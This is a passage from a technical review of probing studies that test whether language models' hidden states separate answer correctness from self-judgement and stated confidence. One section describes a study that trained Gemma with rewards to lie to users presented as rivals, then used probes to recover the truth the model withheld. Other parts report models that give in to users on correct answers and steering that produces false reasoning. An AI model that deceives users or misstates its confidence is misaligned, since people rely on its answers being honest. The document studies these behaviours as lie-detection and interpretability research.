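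$$2\alpha v_t + 2\beta (p-q)\, v_c + 2\eta (p+q-1)\, v_x.$$

In the sample of 1,000 answers, $p - q = 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, so the ordinary contrast includes 60% of the self-judgement contrast.

### When a correctness direction ranks conflict cases rightly

The average difference between the two kinds of conflict case is

$$\mu_{+-} - \mu_{-+} = 2\alpha v_t - 2\beta v_c.$$

Let $\rho$ be the cosine between $v_t$ and $v_c$. Along the correctness direction, this difference has a length of $2(\alpha - \beta\rho)$. The main-effect contrast for correctness therefore ranks correct but rejected answers above wrong but endorsed ones, on average, only if

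$$\alpha > \beta\rho.$$

The strength of correctness must exceed the strength of self-judgement times the cosine between the two signals. The sum of the two contrasts must meet a stricter condition. Its dot product with the difference is $4(\alpha^2 - \beta^2)$, so it ranks the conflict cases correctly only if correctness is the stronger signal, whatever the angle between them.

Now let correctness have strength 1, self-judgement strength 2, and the cosine between them be 0.6. Since 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 is greater than 1, the correctness contrast fails. Leaving out the interaction and the noise, the mean scores are:

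| Kind of answer | Along the correctness direction | Along the self-judgement direction | Along the correctness direction, with self-judgement projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and endorsed | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Correct but rejected | −0.2 | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| Wrong but endorsed | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Wrong and rejected | −2.2 | −2.6 | −0.8 |

Conditional prediction holds for both signals. Along the correctness direction, correct answers score higher than wrong ones among endorsed answers (2.2 against 0.2) and among rejected answers (−0.2 against −2.2). Self-judgement also predicts its own label among correct answers and among wrong ones. The hidden state therefore encodes correctness, but wrong answers that were endorsed (0.2) still score above correct answers that were rejected (−0.2), because endorsement moves an answer further along the correctness direction than being correct does.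 In most of Lu's tests, the correctness contrast ranked cases where the two signals conflict in the wrong order.

Projecting out the self-judgement direction means subtracting from $v_t$ the part of it that lies along $v_c$:

$$u = \frac{v_t - \rho v_c}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

This new direction is at right angles to $v_c$, so endorsement no longer affects the score. The correctness signal keeps a length of $\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 0.8$, and the conflict cases are now in the right order. If the scores also have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC on the conflict cases rises from 0.39 to 0.87. Among endorsed answers, the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.87 because removing the $v_c$ component also removed part of the correctness signal.

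*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) explains in more general terms why this works. It distinguishes the vector that a feature adds to the hidden state from the vector that a probe uses to read the feature. To avoid interference, a probe for one feature must be at right angles to the vector that the other feature adds, but it need not be at right angles to the other feature's probe. In the example, the correctness probe that ignores self-judgement and the self-judgement probe that ignores correctness have a cosine of −0.6, so two signals can be perfectly separated even when the cosine between their probes is far from zero.

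The projection depends on a good estimate of $v_c$. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that removing a fitted direction can also remove features the researcher wants to keep. For example, a researcher might estimate the self-judgement direction by subtracting the mean of all rejected answers from the mean of all endorsed ones. In the sample of 1,000, 75% of the endorsed answers are correct but only 12.5% of the rejected ones are, so this estimate also includes much of the correctness signal. Projecting it out reduces the gap between correct and wrong answers among endorsed ones from 1.6 to 1.3. The gap on the conflict cases grows from 1.6 to 2.1, because the score now falls slightly when the model endorses an answer.

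So a probe can do better on the conflict cases but predict correctness worse overall. In the extreme case, self-judgement with its sign reversed ranks every conflict case correctly, although its AUC for correctness on the whole sample is 0.20. A convincing test therefore needs conditional prediction as well as conflict ordering. Lu uses all four kinds of answer to estimate the separate effects of correctness and self-judgement on the score. The analysis compares answers to the same question, which removes anything the question adds to both hidden states, such as a trace of its difficulty.

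### When the training data contain no conflict cases

A probe cannot learn to distinguish two labels that agree on all its training examples. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The system prompt contains a secret bit. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for the bit, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model replies with a letter, and the code that links letters to values changes on every trial, so the letter alone does not reveal which value the model gave.

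When an ally asks, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe trained on ally trials have the same labels and hidden states and are the same probe. When a rival asks, the two labels are opposites. If a probe ranks a pair of trials correctly for one label, it ranks that pair incorrectly for the other, so its AUC for truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

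Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUC for truth of 0.006 on the rival trials, over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs on the same hidden states, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The second probe could not have achieved its score with a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's identity, because the truth equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival.

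If the prescribed answer replaces self-judgement in the additive model, training a probe only on ally trials amounts to using the sum of the two contrasts, and every rival trial is a conflict case. The probe should then succeed where the truth signal is stronger and fail where the prescribed-answer signal is stronger. The ally-trained probes that failed at the last layer classified truth perfectly at earlier layers, which is consistent with the prescribed-answer signal growing stronger towards the output. The formula applies only approximately because Jayabahu's probes were logistic regressions.

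A probe can succeed even when its labels are aliased. Two other models learned to give every rival the same value regardless of the truth, so they lied to them about half the time. Probes trained on these models' ally trials had AUCs of 0.82 and 0.97 on rival trials.

The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-trained probe about 350, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The mixed probe also needed rival trials with known truth labels, which might not be available for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. And since the prompt states the bit, the probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu partly addressed this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the mixed probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated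 bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is good evidence against simple copying, but no model lied reliably in this version.

These results show what can go wrong when a correctness dataset is made up of easy questions. Correctness and self-judgement nearly always agree on such questions, so the two are almost perfectly aliased. The results do not directly show how truth and confidence relate, because a prescribed answer is not a measure of confidence.

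Comparisons between conditions can also mislead when each condition gets its own probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different wordings of the instruction about rivals. When he trained a new probe for each wording, the AUCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on a fifteenth wording and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new probe and the unchanged one were both perfect on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Much of the apparent difference between wordings therefore came from the probes. The same could be true of differences between domains when researchers train a separate probe for each. But an unchanged probe can also do worse than a new one. When Jayabahu took probes from the game with a stated bit to the queue version, one fell to 0.282, while new probes trained on the queue version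 reached 1.000.

### Changing one signal and watching the other

A direction that ranks conflict cases correctly may still have no effect on the model's behaviour. *RAVEL* (2024) measures independent control with two scores. One is how often an intervention on a feature changes the intended attribute of the model's output, and the other is how often the remaining attributes stay the same. It may be impossible to maximise both scores at once, because the model may not represent the attributes separately.

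This is awkward to apply to correctness, because changing the hidden state cannot make 197 the right answer to "What is 14 × 14?" An intervention can only change what the model does, such as whether it revises the answer or rejects it when asked. A researcher therefore has to choose a behaviour to represent the truth signal and show that it can change while confidence stays constant.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a classifier may separate two classes even if no consistent direction can be used to manipulate them. Jayabahu tested this by adding probe directions to the hidden states of a model that lied on instruction. On trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged only from 0.37 to 0.52 with the mixed probe's direction, but from 0.16 to 0.93 with the ally-trained direction, although the latter predicted the truth less well.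 In the reward-trained Gemma model, the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. Adding the same vector on every trial may simply favour one answer, so the experiment cannot rule out that the model uses the truth signal in some other way.

Changing the conversation is easier than changing a hidden state. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked models short factual questions, then sent a follow-up message that repeated the question, agreed, objected or supplied an answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was steady or rising, while the probability of the answer's tokens often rose. The probability the model assigned to its own answer being true hardly moved, except when the user talked it out of a correct answer, in which case it fell by 0.85 on average. Tran argues that measures that respond so differently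 cannot all be estimates of a single underlying confidence. That conclusion about confidence is reasonable, but the experiment does not show that the signals can be controlled independently, because a new message changes the whole hidden state.

Tran also trained a correctness probe on the first answers and applied it unchanged to the later ones. Its score rose when a wrong answer became correct, as a truth probe's should, but it also rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score therefore seems to follow whether the model keeps an answer more than whether the answer is true. The pattern held for that model on questions the probe had not seen. The Llama-3-8B results gave some support after Tran trimmed that model's answers, but the pattern did not hold for the other four models.

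## Correctness against the model's own yes-or-no judgement

In July 2026 Lu applied the conflict-ordering test to four instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow requests): Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In most of these tests the ranking of conflict cases was reversed, and the reversal held up under many controls. But the result comes from a narrow range of questions and is weaker evidence about whether these models represent correctness at all.

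### Building the sample

The first domain is arithmetic, made up of word problems and some competition problems that each have a single number as the answer. Lu had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, attempt 16,700 such problems eight times each, then dropped those it always solved and those that led to the longest solutions. About 60% of the remaining 5,549 problems come from GSM8K. The second domain is recall of film casts, with 17,856 questions of the form "Who acted as [character] in the movie [movie]?", which Lu took from the data of Orgad and colleagues. The models wrote brief reasoning before giving the number in arithmetic, but gave only a name for films.

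Each of the four models answered every question eight times, with some randomness in its word choice. Lu kept a question only if the model had produced at least one correct and one wrong answer, and drew one of each. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, allowing only "Yes" or "No". A probability of at least 0.7 for "Yes" counted as endorsement, and 0.3 or less as rejection. If either answer in a pair fell between those values, Lu discarded both.

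The hidden states come from the last token of the answer, at every layer. The text ends at that token, so it does not include the question about the model's belief. A direction that predicts self-judgement from these states is therefore predicting a yes-or-no answer that the model has not yet given.

The models judged their own answers very differently, as these shares, calculated from Lu's counts, show:

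| Model | Domain | Pairs kept | Correct answers endorsed | Wrong answers endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | 2,307 | 93% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films | 912 | 84% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 1,539 | 41% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films | 2,780 | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Arithmetic | 2,370 | 45% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films | 1,660 | 28% | 9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Arithmetic | 362 | 71% | 61% |
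| OLMo-3-7B | Films | 508 | 74% | 23% |

Qwen2.5-7B judged most of its answers correct, including three quarters of its wrong arithmetic answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B judged most of their correct answers incorrect in both domains. The conflict cases are therefore mainly wrong answers judged correct in the first model and correct answers judged incorrect in the other two, so a result shared by all three is unlikely to come from one kind of misjudgement.

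### How the directions ranked the conflict cases

Lu scored each direction only on the conflict cases and averaged its AUC over the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. Fitting a direction in one of the two domains and testing it in the other gives two tests per model, or eight across the four models.

The first test used the standard difference of class means, computed from correctness labels without the model's own judgements. In all eight transfers, this direction ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above correct answers it had rejected. The AUC for that reversed order ranged from 0.567 to 0.874, and every 95% interval lay above 0.5. Lu also tried the contrast using only answers the model had judged correctly, subtracting wrong and rejected answers from correct and endorsed ones. This direction also reversed the order in 256 of 280 combinations of layer and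 transfer.

Such directions include part of the self-judgement shift, so some reversal is expected. Lu therefore switched to the two main-effect contrasts, which avoid this mixture, and tested them first within a single domain. Lu derived the directions from four fifths of the questions and tested them on the remaining fifth.

The self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement in all eight combinations of model and domain, with AUCs from 0.649 to 0.915. Even without a change of domain, the correctness direction predicted correctness in only one combination, Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, with an AUC of 0.693. The other seven AUCs were between 0.219 and 0.483, and the two for Qwen2.5-7B were close enough to 0.5 to be chance.

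Llama's arithmetic answers are the only ones in these tests where both signals put the conflict cases in the right order, with the self-judgement direction scoring 0.652. But a correctness direction from those same answers scored 0.222 on film casts. The table gives the results for all eight transfers, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The last column converts the first test to the same scale, so a value below 0.5 in either of the last two columns means the order is reversed.

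| Model | Fitted on, tested on | Self-judgement direction, AUC for self-judgement | Correctness direction, AUC for correctness | Correctness labels only, AUC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic, films | 0.750 (0.715–0.782) | 0.300 (0.263–0.339) | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films, arithmetic | 0.670 (0.629–0.708) | 0.368 (0.332–0.414) | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic, films | 0.823 (0.796–0.848) | 0.222 (0.191–0.252) | 0.206 |
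| Llama-3.1-8B | Films, arithmetic | 0.572 (0.540–0.603) | 0.434 (0.400–0.471) | 0.433 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Arithmetic, films | 0.708 (0.679–0.736) | 0.286 (0.259–0.321) | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films, arithmetic | 0.781 (0.753–0.802) | 0.215 (0.196–0.246) | 0.212 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Arithmetic, films | 0.928 (0.899–0.950) | 0.167 (0.119–0.243) | 0.126 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films, arithmetic | 0.776 (0.726–0.821) | 0.441 (0.379–0.511) | 0.314 |

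Every self-judgement direction still tracked self-judgement in the new domain, while every correctness direction scored below 0.5, seven of the eight reliably so. The last two columns are almost the same except for OLMo's film direction. Removing the mixture that comes from the labels changed very little, so that mixture can't be the main reason for the reversal. Even when the four kinds of answer are balanced, the direction along which the hidden states of correct and wrong answers differ reflects endorsement more than correctness.

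Lu then applied the same directions, unchanged, to two further sets. Lu drew 400 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional knowledge, and 790 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, in a version with one true and one false option. Lu inserted each option letter as if the model had chosen it and asked for the usual verdict. All 16 AUCs for self-judgement were above 0.5 (0.544 to 0.823), and all 16 for correctness were below 0.5 (0.206 to 0.487), although five of the intervals for correctness reached 0.5. These sets cover more subjects, but the models were judging answers they had not chosen, and Llama had only 13 correct but rejected cases on MMLU.

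### Two directions with nearly one ranking

Lu's main summary measure is the gap between two AUCs, the self-judgement direction's AUC for self-judgement minus the correctness direction's AUC for correctness. It ranges from 0.138 to 0.761 across the eight transfers. Because of how the gap is calculated, a large value is evidence against the hidden states keeping the two signals apart, although it may look like evidence for it.

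On conflict cases, a direction's AUCs for the two labels must add up to 1. When Lu applied Qwen2.5-14B's film directions to arithmetic, the self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement with an AUC of 0.781, and the correctness direction predicted it with an AUC of 0.785. The gap between the self-judgement and correctness AUCs is large when both directions follow self-judgement. For example, two identical directions, each with an AUC of 0.75 for self-judgement, would produce a gap of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

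Lu's analysis of all four kinds of answer, which compares answers to the same question, gives a similar picture. For Llama's arithmetic directions on film answers, the coefficients were:

| Score | Effect of correctness | Effect of endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judgement direction | 0.231 | 0.615 |
| Correctness direction | 0.211 | 0.554 |

The labels run from −1 to +1, so being correct raises the correctness score by 2 × 0.211, or about 0.42 standard deviations, while endorsement raises it by about 1.11. A correct but rejected answer therefore scores about 0.69 below a wrong but endorsed one. The effect of correctness is still positive in all eight transfers, with its interval above zero. The hidden states therefore differ by correctness along these directions after accounting for self-judgement, but the difference is too small to outweigh endorsement when the two conflict.

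In six of the eight transfers, the score along the self-judgement direction depended on correctness at least slightly more than the score along the correctness direction did. One can also combine the two scores so that endorsement cancels out. For Llama in the table, subtracting 0.90 times the self-judgement score from the correctness score leaves a correctness effect of 0.211 − 0.208 = 0.003. The same calculation leaves an effect within 0.05 of zero in seven transfers and 0.09 in the eighth, OLMo's arithmetic directions on films. The two transferred directions therefore contain hardly any information about correctness in the new domain separate from self-judgement, though some other direction might.

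### What the controls rule out

Most of Lu's controls recompute the gap after removing a possible alternative cause. For example, if endorsed answers came mainly from easy questions, a "self-judgement direction" could track question difficulty instead. To control for this, Lu refitted both directions on the difference between the hidden states of the correct and wrong answers to the same question, which cancels anything the two states share. The gaps then ranged from 0.130 to 0.748, nearly the same as before, so the directions reflect something about the answers.

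Another candidate explanation is the probability the model assigned to its own wording. Lu measured the average log-probability of each answer's tokens and removed from every score what that measure and the answer's length could predict. All eight gaps stayed above zero, at 0.180 to 0.751. On its own, log-probability gave AUCs for correctness above 0.5 on the film conflict cases in all four models (0.546 to 0.692) and below 0.5 on the arithmetic ones (0.232 to 0.487), so it could not have produced the same reversal in both domains. In each model it also separated the film conflict cases better than any correctness direction that Lu fitted, which counts against the idea that hidden states are a better guide to correctness.

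On arithmetic, the two kinds of conflict case differed in length by more than a standard deviation in two models, so Lu repeated the comparison using only cases of similar length, counting the question and answer together. The gap for Llama's film directions, the smallest in the main results, rose from 0.138 to 0.415, which means the difference in length had masked part of the effect. The gap for OLMo's film directions fell from 0.334 to 0.198, on fewer than half of the original cases, but its interval still excluded zero.

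The composition of the test set alone might produce a gap, since some sets have ten times as many cases of one kind as of the other. To check this, Lu shuffled the labels in the source domain 100 times, and separately replaced the fitted directions with random ones 100 times. The resulting gaps averaged about zero, and in all 16 comparisons the real gap lay above the range that held 95% of them. This rules out the test set's composition alone as the explanation. But shuffling also removes any connection between the labels and confidence, so the check can't show what kind of confidence the real directions follow.

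A direction might simply predict that the model is about to say "Yes", whatever the question. To test this on MMLU and TruthfulQA, Lu asked the model to reply X if the answer was correct and Y if it was not, then swapped the letters and combined the two results. All 16 gaps remained positive, from 0.176 to 0.682, though four had intervals that included zero, all in conflict sets with only 13 or 4 correct answers that the model had rejected. A habit of saying "Yes" therefore cannot explain the verdicts in the test sets. This control covers half of the design, because the directions themselves still came from yes-or-no verdicts.

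Because those tests used inserted option letters, Lu also removed the effects of the letter and its probability. Fifteen of the 16 gaps remained. The exception was the gap for OLMo's film direction on TruthfulQA, which fell from 0.193 to −0.030, so letter identity and option probability could explain that gap.

When Lu repeated the random draw of one correct and one wrong answer for Qwen2.5-7B, the gaps were 0.448 and 0.249 instead of 0.450 and 0.302. In 159 film questions, more than one actor could be the correct answer, often because the role was missing or listed as "Himself". Leaving those questions out changed no gap by more than 0.03. A correct actor's name with an unusual spelling would still count as wrong.

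### How far the result reaches

The largest limitation is the sample, which excludes questions that a model always answers correctly or always gets wrong. After the confidence filter, between 3% (OLMo on films) and 43% (Qwen2.5-14B on arithmetic) of the questions remained. If a model names the right actor in one attempt out of eight, the correct answer may be little more than a lucky guess, and there is no reason for the hidden state to mark it as correct. A weak correctness signal in this sample therefore does not rule out a strong one for facts that the model knows well. Lu concedes that the sample cannot show how common conflict cases are in ordinary use.

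The confidence filter matters less. Lu raised the threshold from 0.5, which keeps every verdict, to 0.8. The gap was positive in 228 of the 280 combinations of layer and transfer at 0.5, and in 251 at 0.8. The pattern therefore appears even when uncertain verdicts are kept, though less consistently.

Confidence can also vary among answers with the same yes-or-no label. Endorsed answers include those with a 0.71 probability of "Yes" and those with 0.99. If correct answers cluster near the top of that range, correct endorsed answers will have higher confidence than wrong ones, and the "correctness direction" will be partly a confidence direction. That would explain why balancing the four kinds of answer made so little difference. A stricter test would compare correct and wrong answers with almost the same probability of "Yes".

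As with Jayabahu's ally-trained probes, AUCs below 0.5 do not show that the models fail to represent correctness. This objection has less force here because Lu's main-effect contrasts use all four kinds of answer. But the contrasts are differences of means, and logistic regression on a balanced set of film answers might find a direction that cancels the self-judgement shift. Lu acknowledges that the study did not test nonlinear predictors or predictors adapted to the target task. If such a probe succeeded, it would show that correctness is available in the hidden states, but the ordinary directions would still track self-judgement when applied to a new domain.

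Lu ran no interventions and describes the results as associations, so they don't show that a model uses either direction when it gives its verdict. Lu notes that the yes-or-no verdicts could come from the model checking its work, but also from a sense of familiarity, commitment to an answer already given, or a policy about when to agree. All four models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and they wrote their own answers in only two domains.

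### A probe that follows the answer a model keeps

Tran's dialogues give some support to commitment as an explanation, because the unchanged correctness probe seemed to track the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept. The probe was a logistic regression on last-layer hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens. Qwen2.5-7B got 81 trivia questions wrong both at first and after a simple request to answer again. On these questions, the probe's score, which runs from 0 to 1, still rose by 0.38 on average.

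The probability the model assigned to its own answer being true, a form of self-judgement, rose by only 0.012 on the same questions. The score of a probe that tracked self-judgement would have barely changed. Both studies found correctness probes that favour wrong answers, but self-judgement explains the pattern in Lu's data and not in Tran's. Both results can be right, because the probes differ in layer, position and fitting method, and because a second turn of conversation changes the hidden state in ways that a single answer does not.

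The figure of 0.38 is inflated because Tran's main analysis scored the same questions used to train the probe. The probe had separated the first answers to those questions perfectly, so scores for wrong answers started near zero and could move almost only upward. When Tran refitted the probe without the test questions, the score for Qwen2.5-7B still rose by 0.32, and no probe trained on shuffled labels reached that level. The score for Llama-3-8B rose by 0.20 after a request to answer again and by 0.12 after the user agreed with the answer. The score fell for Mistral-7B and Phi-4. For Qwen2.5-14B, it fell by 0.10 after the request and rose by 0.12 after agreement.

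Only cases where the model kept a wrong answer can show whether the score tracks truth or persistence, and the evidence from those cases is good for one model but limited for others. When the answer changed, the score moved with its correctness, rising by 0.64 when Qwen2.5-7B adopted the right answer from the user and falling by 0.35 when the user persuaded it to abandon a right answer.

In one comparison, the model's self-judgement predicted correctness better than a hidden-state probe did once a user had challenged the model's answers. Tran scored 195 trivia answers from Qwen2.5-7B before and after a user challenged each one and proposed a false alternative. On questions not used to train the probe, the probe's AUC for correctness fell from 0.85 to 0.65 after the challenge, while the AUC of the model's own probability that its answer was true went from 0.85 to 0.86.

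### A shared direction for approval and assent

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, ran interventions on eight models. They first asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose statements of opinion, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and from a roughly balanced set of 134 found the direction along which the hidden states varied most. At layer 28, an answer's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model favoured support.

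Lu and colleagues then asked the model to judge claims with a definite truth value, such as "'a' comes before 'b' in alphabetical order", as right or wrong. They found the main axis for this task separately. Scores along the two axes correlated at 0.995, although the vectors correlated at only 0.64. They take this as a sign that the model places "good" and "true" on a common scale, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis. Assent means the model's agreement with a claim, so the axis is closer to a measure of the model's own judgement than to a measure of correctness.

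For most of the models, position on the axis predicted the model's own verdicts on alphabetical order better than it predicted the truth. With Qwen2.5-3B, the AUC was 0.999 for verdicts and 0.719 for truth. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis mainly reflects internal confidence. This fits their largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, less well. It judged 78% of the claims correctly, but its position on the axis predicted truth with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.938 for its own verdicts. Mistral-7B's verdicts were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, yet its AUC for truth was 0.887. In both cases the hidden states separated true claims from false ones better than the verdicts did, which would happen if the model were biased towards one of the two answers.

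Lu and colleagues added the axis to the hidden states, in either direction, while the models reasoned about a question and then answered it. On 30 questions from TruthfulQA, pushing against the truth made wrong answers more likely, and the reasoning changed to support them. In a task on the alphabetical order of words, a model pushed towards the claim that "ice" precedes "house" wrote that "i" comes before "h". False reasoning that was consistent with the answer became more common in all eight models. The effect was specific to words with a positive or negative sense. In Qwen2.5-14B, the axis shifted choices between "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana".

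This is good evidence that a direction for assent can control a verdict, which Lu's 2026 experiment does not settle. But the models in the 2025 study judged claims that someone else had written, and the axis came from the point just before the verdict, where we would expect a close link to the verdict. Lu and colleagues expect the axis to matter little in a direct calculation such as 3 + 8, and they did not test longer mathematical reasoning. The push changed the reasoning as well as the verdict, so the experiment does not show that a model's judgement of an answer can change while the work behind the answer stays the same.

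## Correctness against stated confidence

Lu asked models to judge their own answers with only "Yes" or "No". Users more often ask for a number or a phrase, such as "90% sure", and many models give high numbers whether or not they are right. A probe on the hidden states can often predict whether an answer is correct better than these numbers can. Some researchers conclude that a model has an accurate estimate of its chances of being right but fails to express it. There is good evidence that the internal signal differs from stated confidence, but the internal signal often reflects how hard the question is rather than whether a given answer is true.

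### A probe for success and a probe for the stated number

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, which Miranda Miao and Lyle Ungar published in March 2026, compares the two signals directly. The study covers three model families (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and questions from MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Miao and Ungar used three kinds of prompt:

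- The answer-only prompt asks for a solution and does not mention confidence.
- The rating-only prompt asks how confident the model is that it can solve the problem, from 0 to 100, and tells it not to solve it.
- The joint prompt asks for the rating first and then for the solution.

Two ridge probes were fitted to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. One used the answer-only prompt to predict expected accuracy, estimated from 50 attempts at each question. The other used the rating-only prompt to predict the confidence number the model would state. On test questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in its target, and the stated-confidence probe up to 85%. The cosine between their weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer. These layer-by-layer results come only from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not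 been further trained to follow instructions.

Miao and Ungar infer that separate parts of the hidden state encode the model's chance of success and the confidence it states. But at the last token of the prompt the model has not yet answered, and expected accuracy is close to confidence, so they are comparing the confidence the model should state with the confidence it does state.

### Three cosines for one pair of signals

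A cosine below 0.04 is about what two random directions would give in a space of this size. The two probes were also trained on different prompts, so their weights may differ partly because the hidden states differ.

Using differences of means instead changes the result. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine between the accuracy contrast and the stated-confidence contrast rose from about zero in early layers to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging confidence in the answer.

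However, the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason, and the joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution. The conditions differed in the instruction to solve the problem, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself caused the reversal.

Nor does a negative cosine mean that the model stores the two signals in opposite directions. Suppose that accuracy and stated confidence shift the hidden state by equal amounts along two directions at right angles, $v_a$ and $v_s$. Half of the questions have high accuracy and half get high stated confidence, with a correlation of $r$ between the two labels. The contrasts are then proportional to $v_a + r v_s$ and $v_s + r v_a$, and the cosine between them is

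$$\frac{2r}{1+r^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.13 would give a cosine of 0.26, and a correlation of −0.35 would give −0.62. The same pair of perpendicular signals could therefore produce both observed values if the joint prompt led the model to state higher confidence on problems it was less likely to solve. Miao and Ungar suspect that it does, because signs of effort may raise the model's stated confidence.

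The paper's best evidence for separation is in an appendix that compares the two signals on the same hidden states. The researchers found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected for random sets. After all the accuracy directions were removed, the stated-confidence probe still explained 96–99% as much variation as before. After the stated-confidence directions were removed, the accuracy probe explained 72–96% as much, depending on the layer. Scores along the most closely related combinations of directions correlated at up to 0.40. The two signals in this model therefore overlap somewhat but are far from identical.

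If the model's confidence ratings hardly follow its success rate, good probes for the two will also have nearly unrelated scores, so this result partly restates how the model behaves. The more informative result is that expected accuracy can be predicted from the hidden state even though the ratings barely reflect it.

### Changing the number a model states

To test whether the stated-confidence direction affects the output, Miao and Ungar added it to the hidden states while the model was giving its rating. They computed the direction by asking the model each question under 11 framings. One framing described the model as extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, and another described it as a capable problem solver. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, then averaged the differences across questions.

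Comparing ratings of the same question removes the effects of topic, difficulty and expected accuracy, leaving largely the effect of the framing. The vector may therefore represent an instruction to sound confident more than an estimate of success.

Even so, the vector had a clear effect. The strongest push they report added a vector three quarters as long as an average hidden state. The table gives the average stated confidence on TriviaQA after pushes in both directions, using vectors made only from MATH problems:

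| Model | Push towards low confidence | No push | Push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 24.2 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.8 | 41.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 59.2 | 64.3 |

The MATH vectors had similar effects on MMLU and TruthfulQA, so they carry over between domains, strongly in two models but weakly in Qwen2.5-7B, the model used for the cosine results. Vectors from the base models also changed the ratings of the instruction-tuned versions. For example, the strongest downward push reduced the average rating of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 87.8 to 11.4.

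Miao and Ungar then used the vector to improve calibration. The accuracy probe predicts the model's chance of solving a problem, and a correction based on separate validation questions adjusts that prediction. A lookup curve then gives how strongly to push the model along the vector so that its stated confidence should match the adjusted prediction. On MATH, this reduced the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The error fell by factors of about 4, 11 and 3, although the paper reports a range of four to seven.

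The improvement is good evidence that the accuracy probe contains useful information. It is weaker evidence that the way the model turns its hidden state into a rating needs repair, because the researchers supply the right number from outside and steer the model until it states that number. They could have shown the user the probe's prediction directly. For this result, they steered only while the model was rating a problem, not solving it. When they steered with the joint prompt, larger changes in stated confidence went with lower accuracy, so in that setting they could not control confidence independently of accuracy.

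### Where the stated confidence forms

A model may form its confidence differently when it predicts whether it will answer correctly than when it rates an answer it has already given. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied ratings of existing answers, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They asked whether the model computes its confidence while answering or only when asked for it.

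Each prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then instructions for rating the answer. The hidden state at the line break cannot reflect instructions that come after it, so any confidence signal there must have formed before the request. Kumaran and colleagues tested for one by changing that hidden state in several ways:

- Adding a high-confidence or low-confidence vector at the line break raised or lowered the rating, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. The same change at the following token had no effect.
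- Replacing the answer's tokens with average values reduced the rating to the lowest class. Restoring only the original hidden state at the line break brought back part of the confidence.
- Putting the hidden state from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same.

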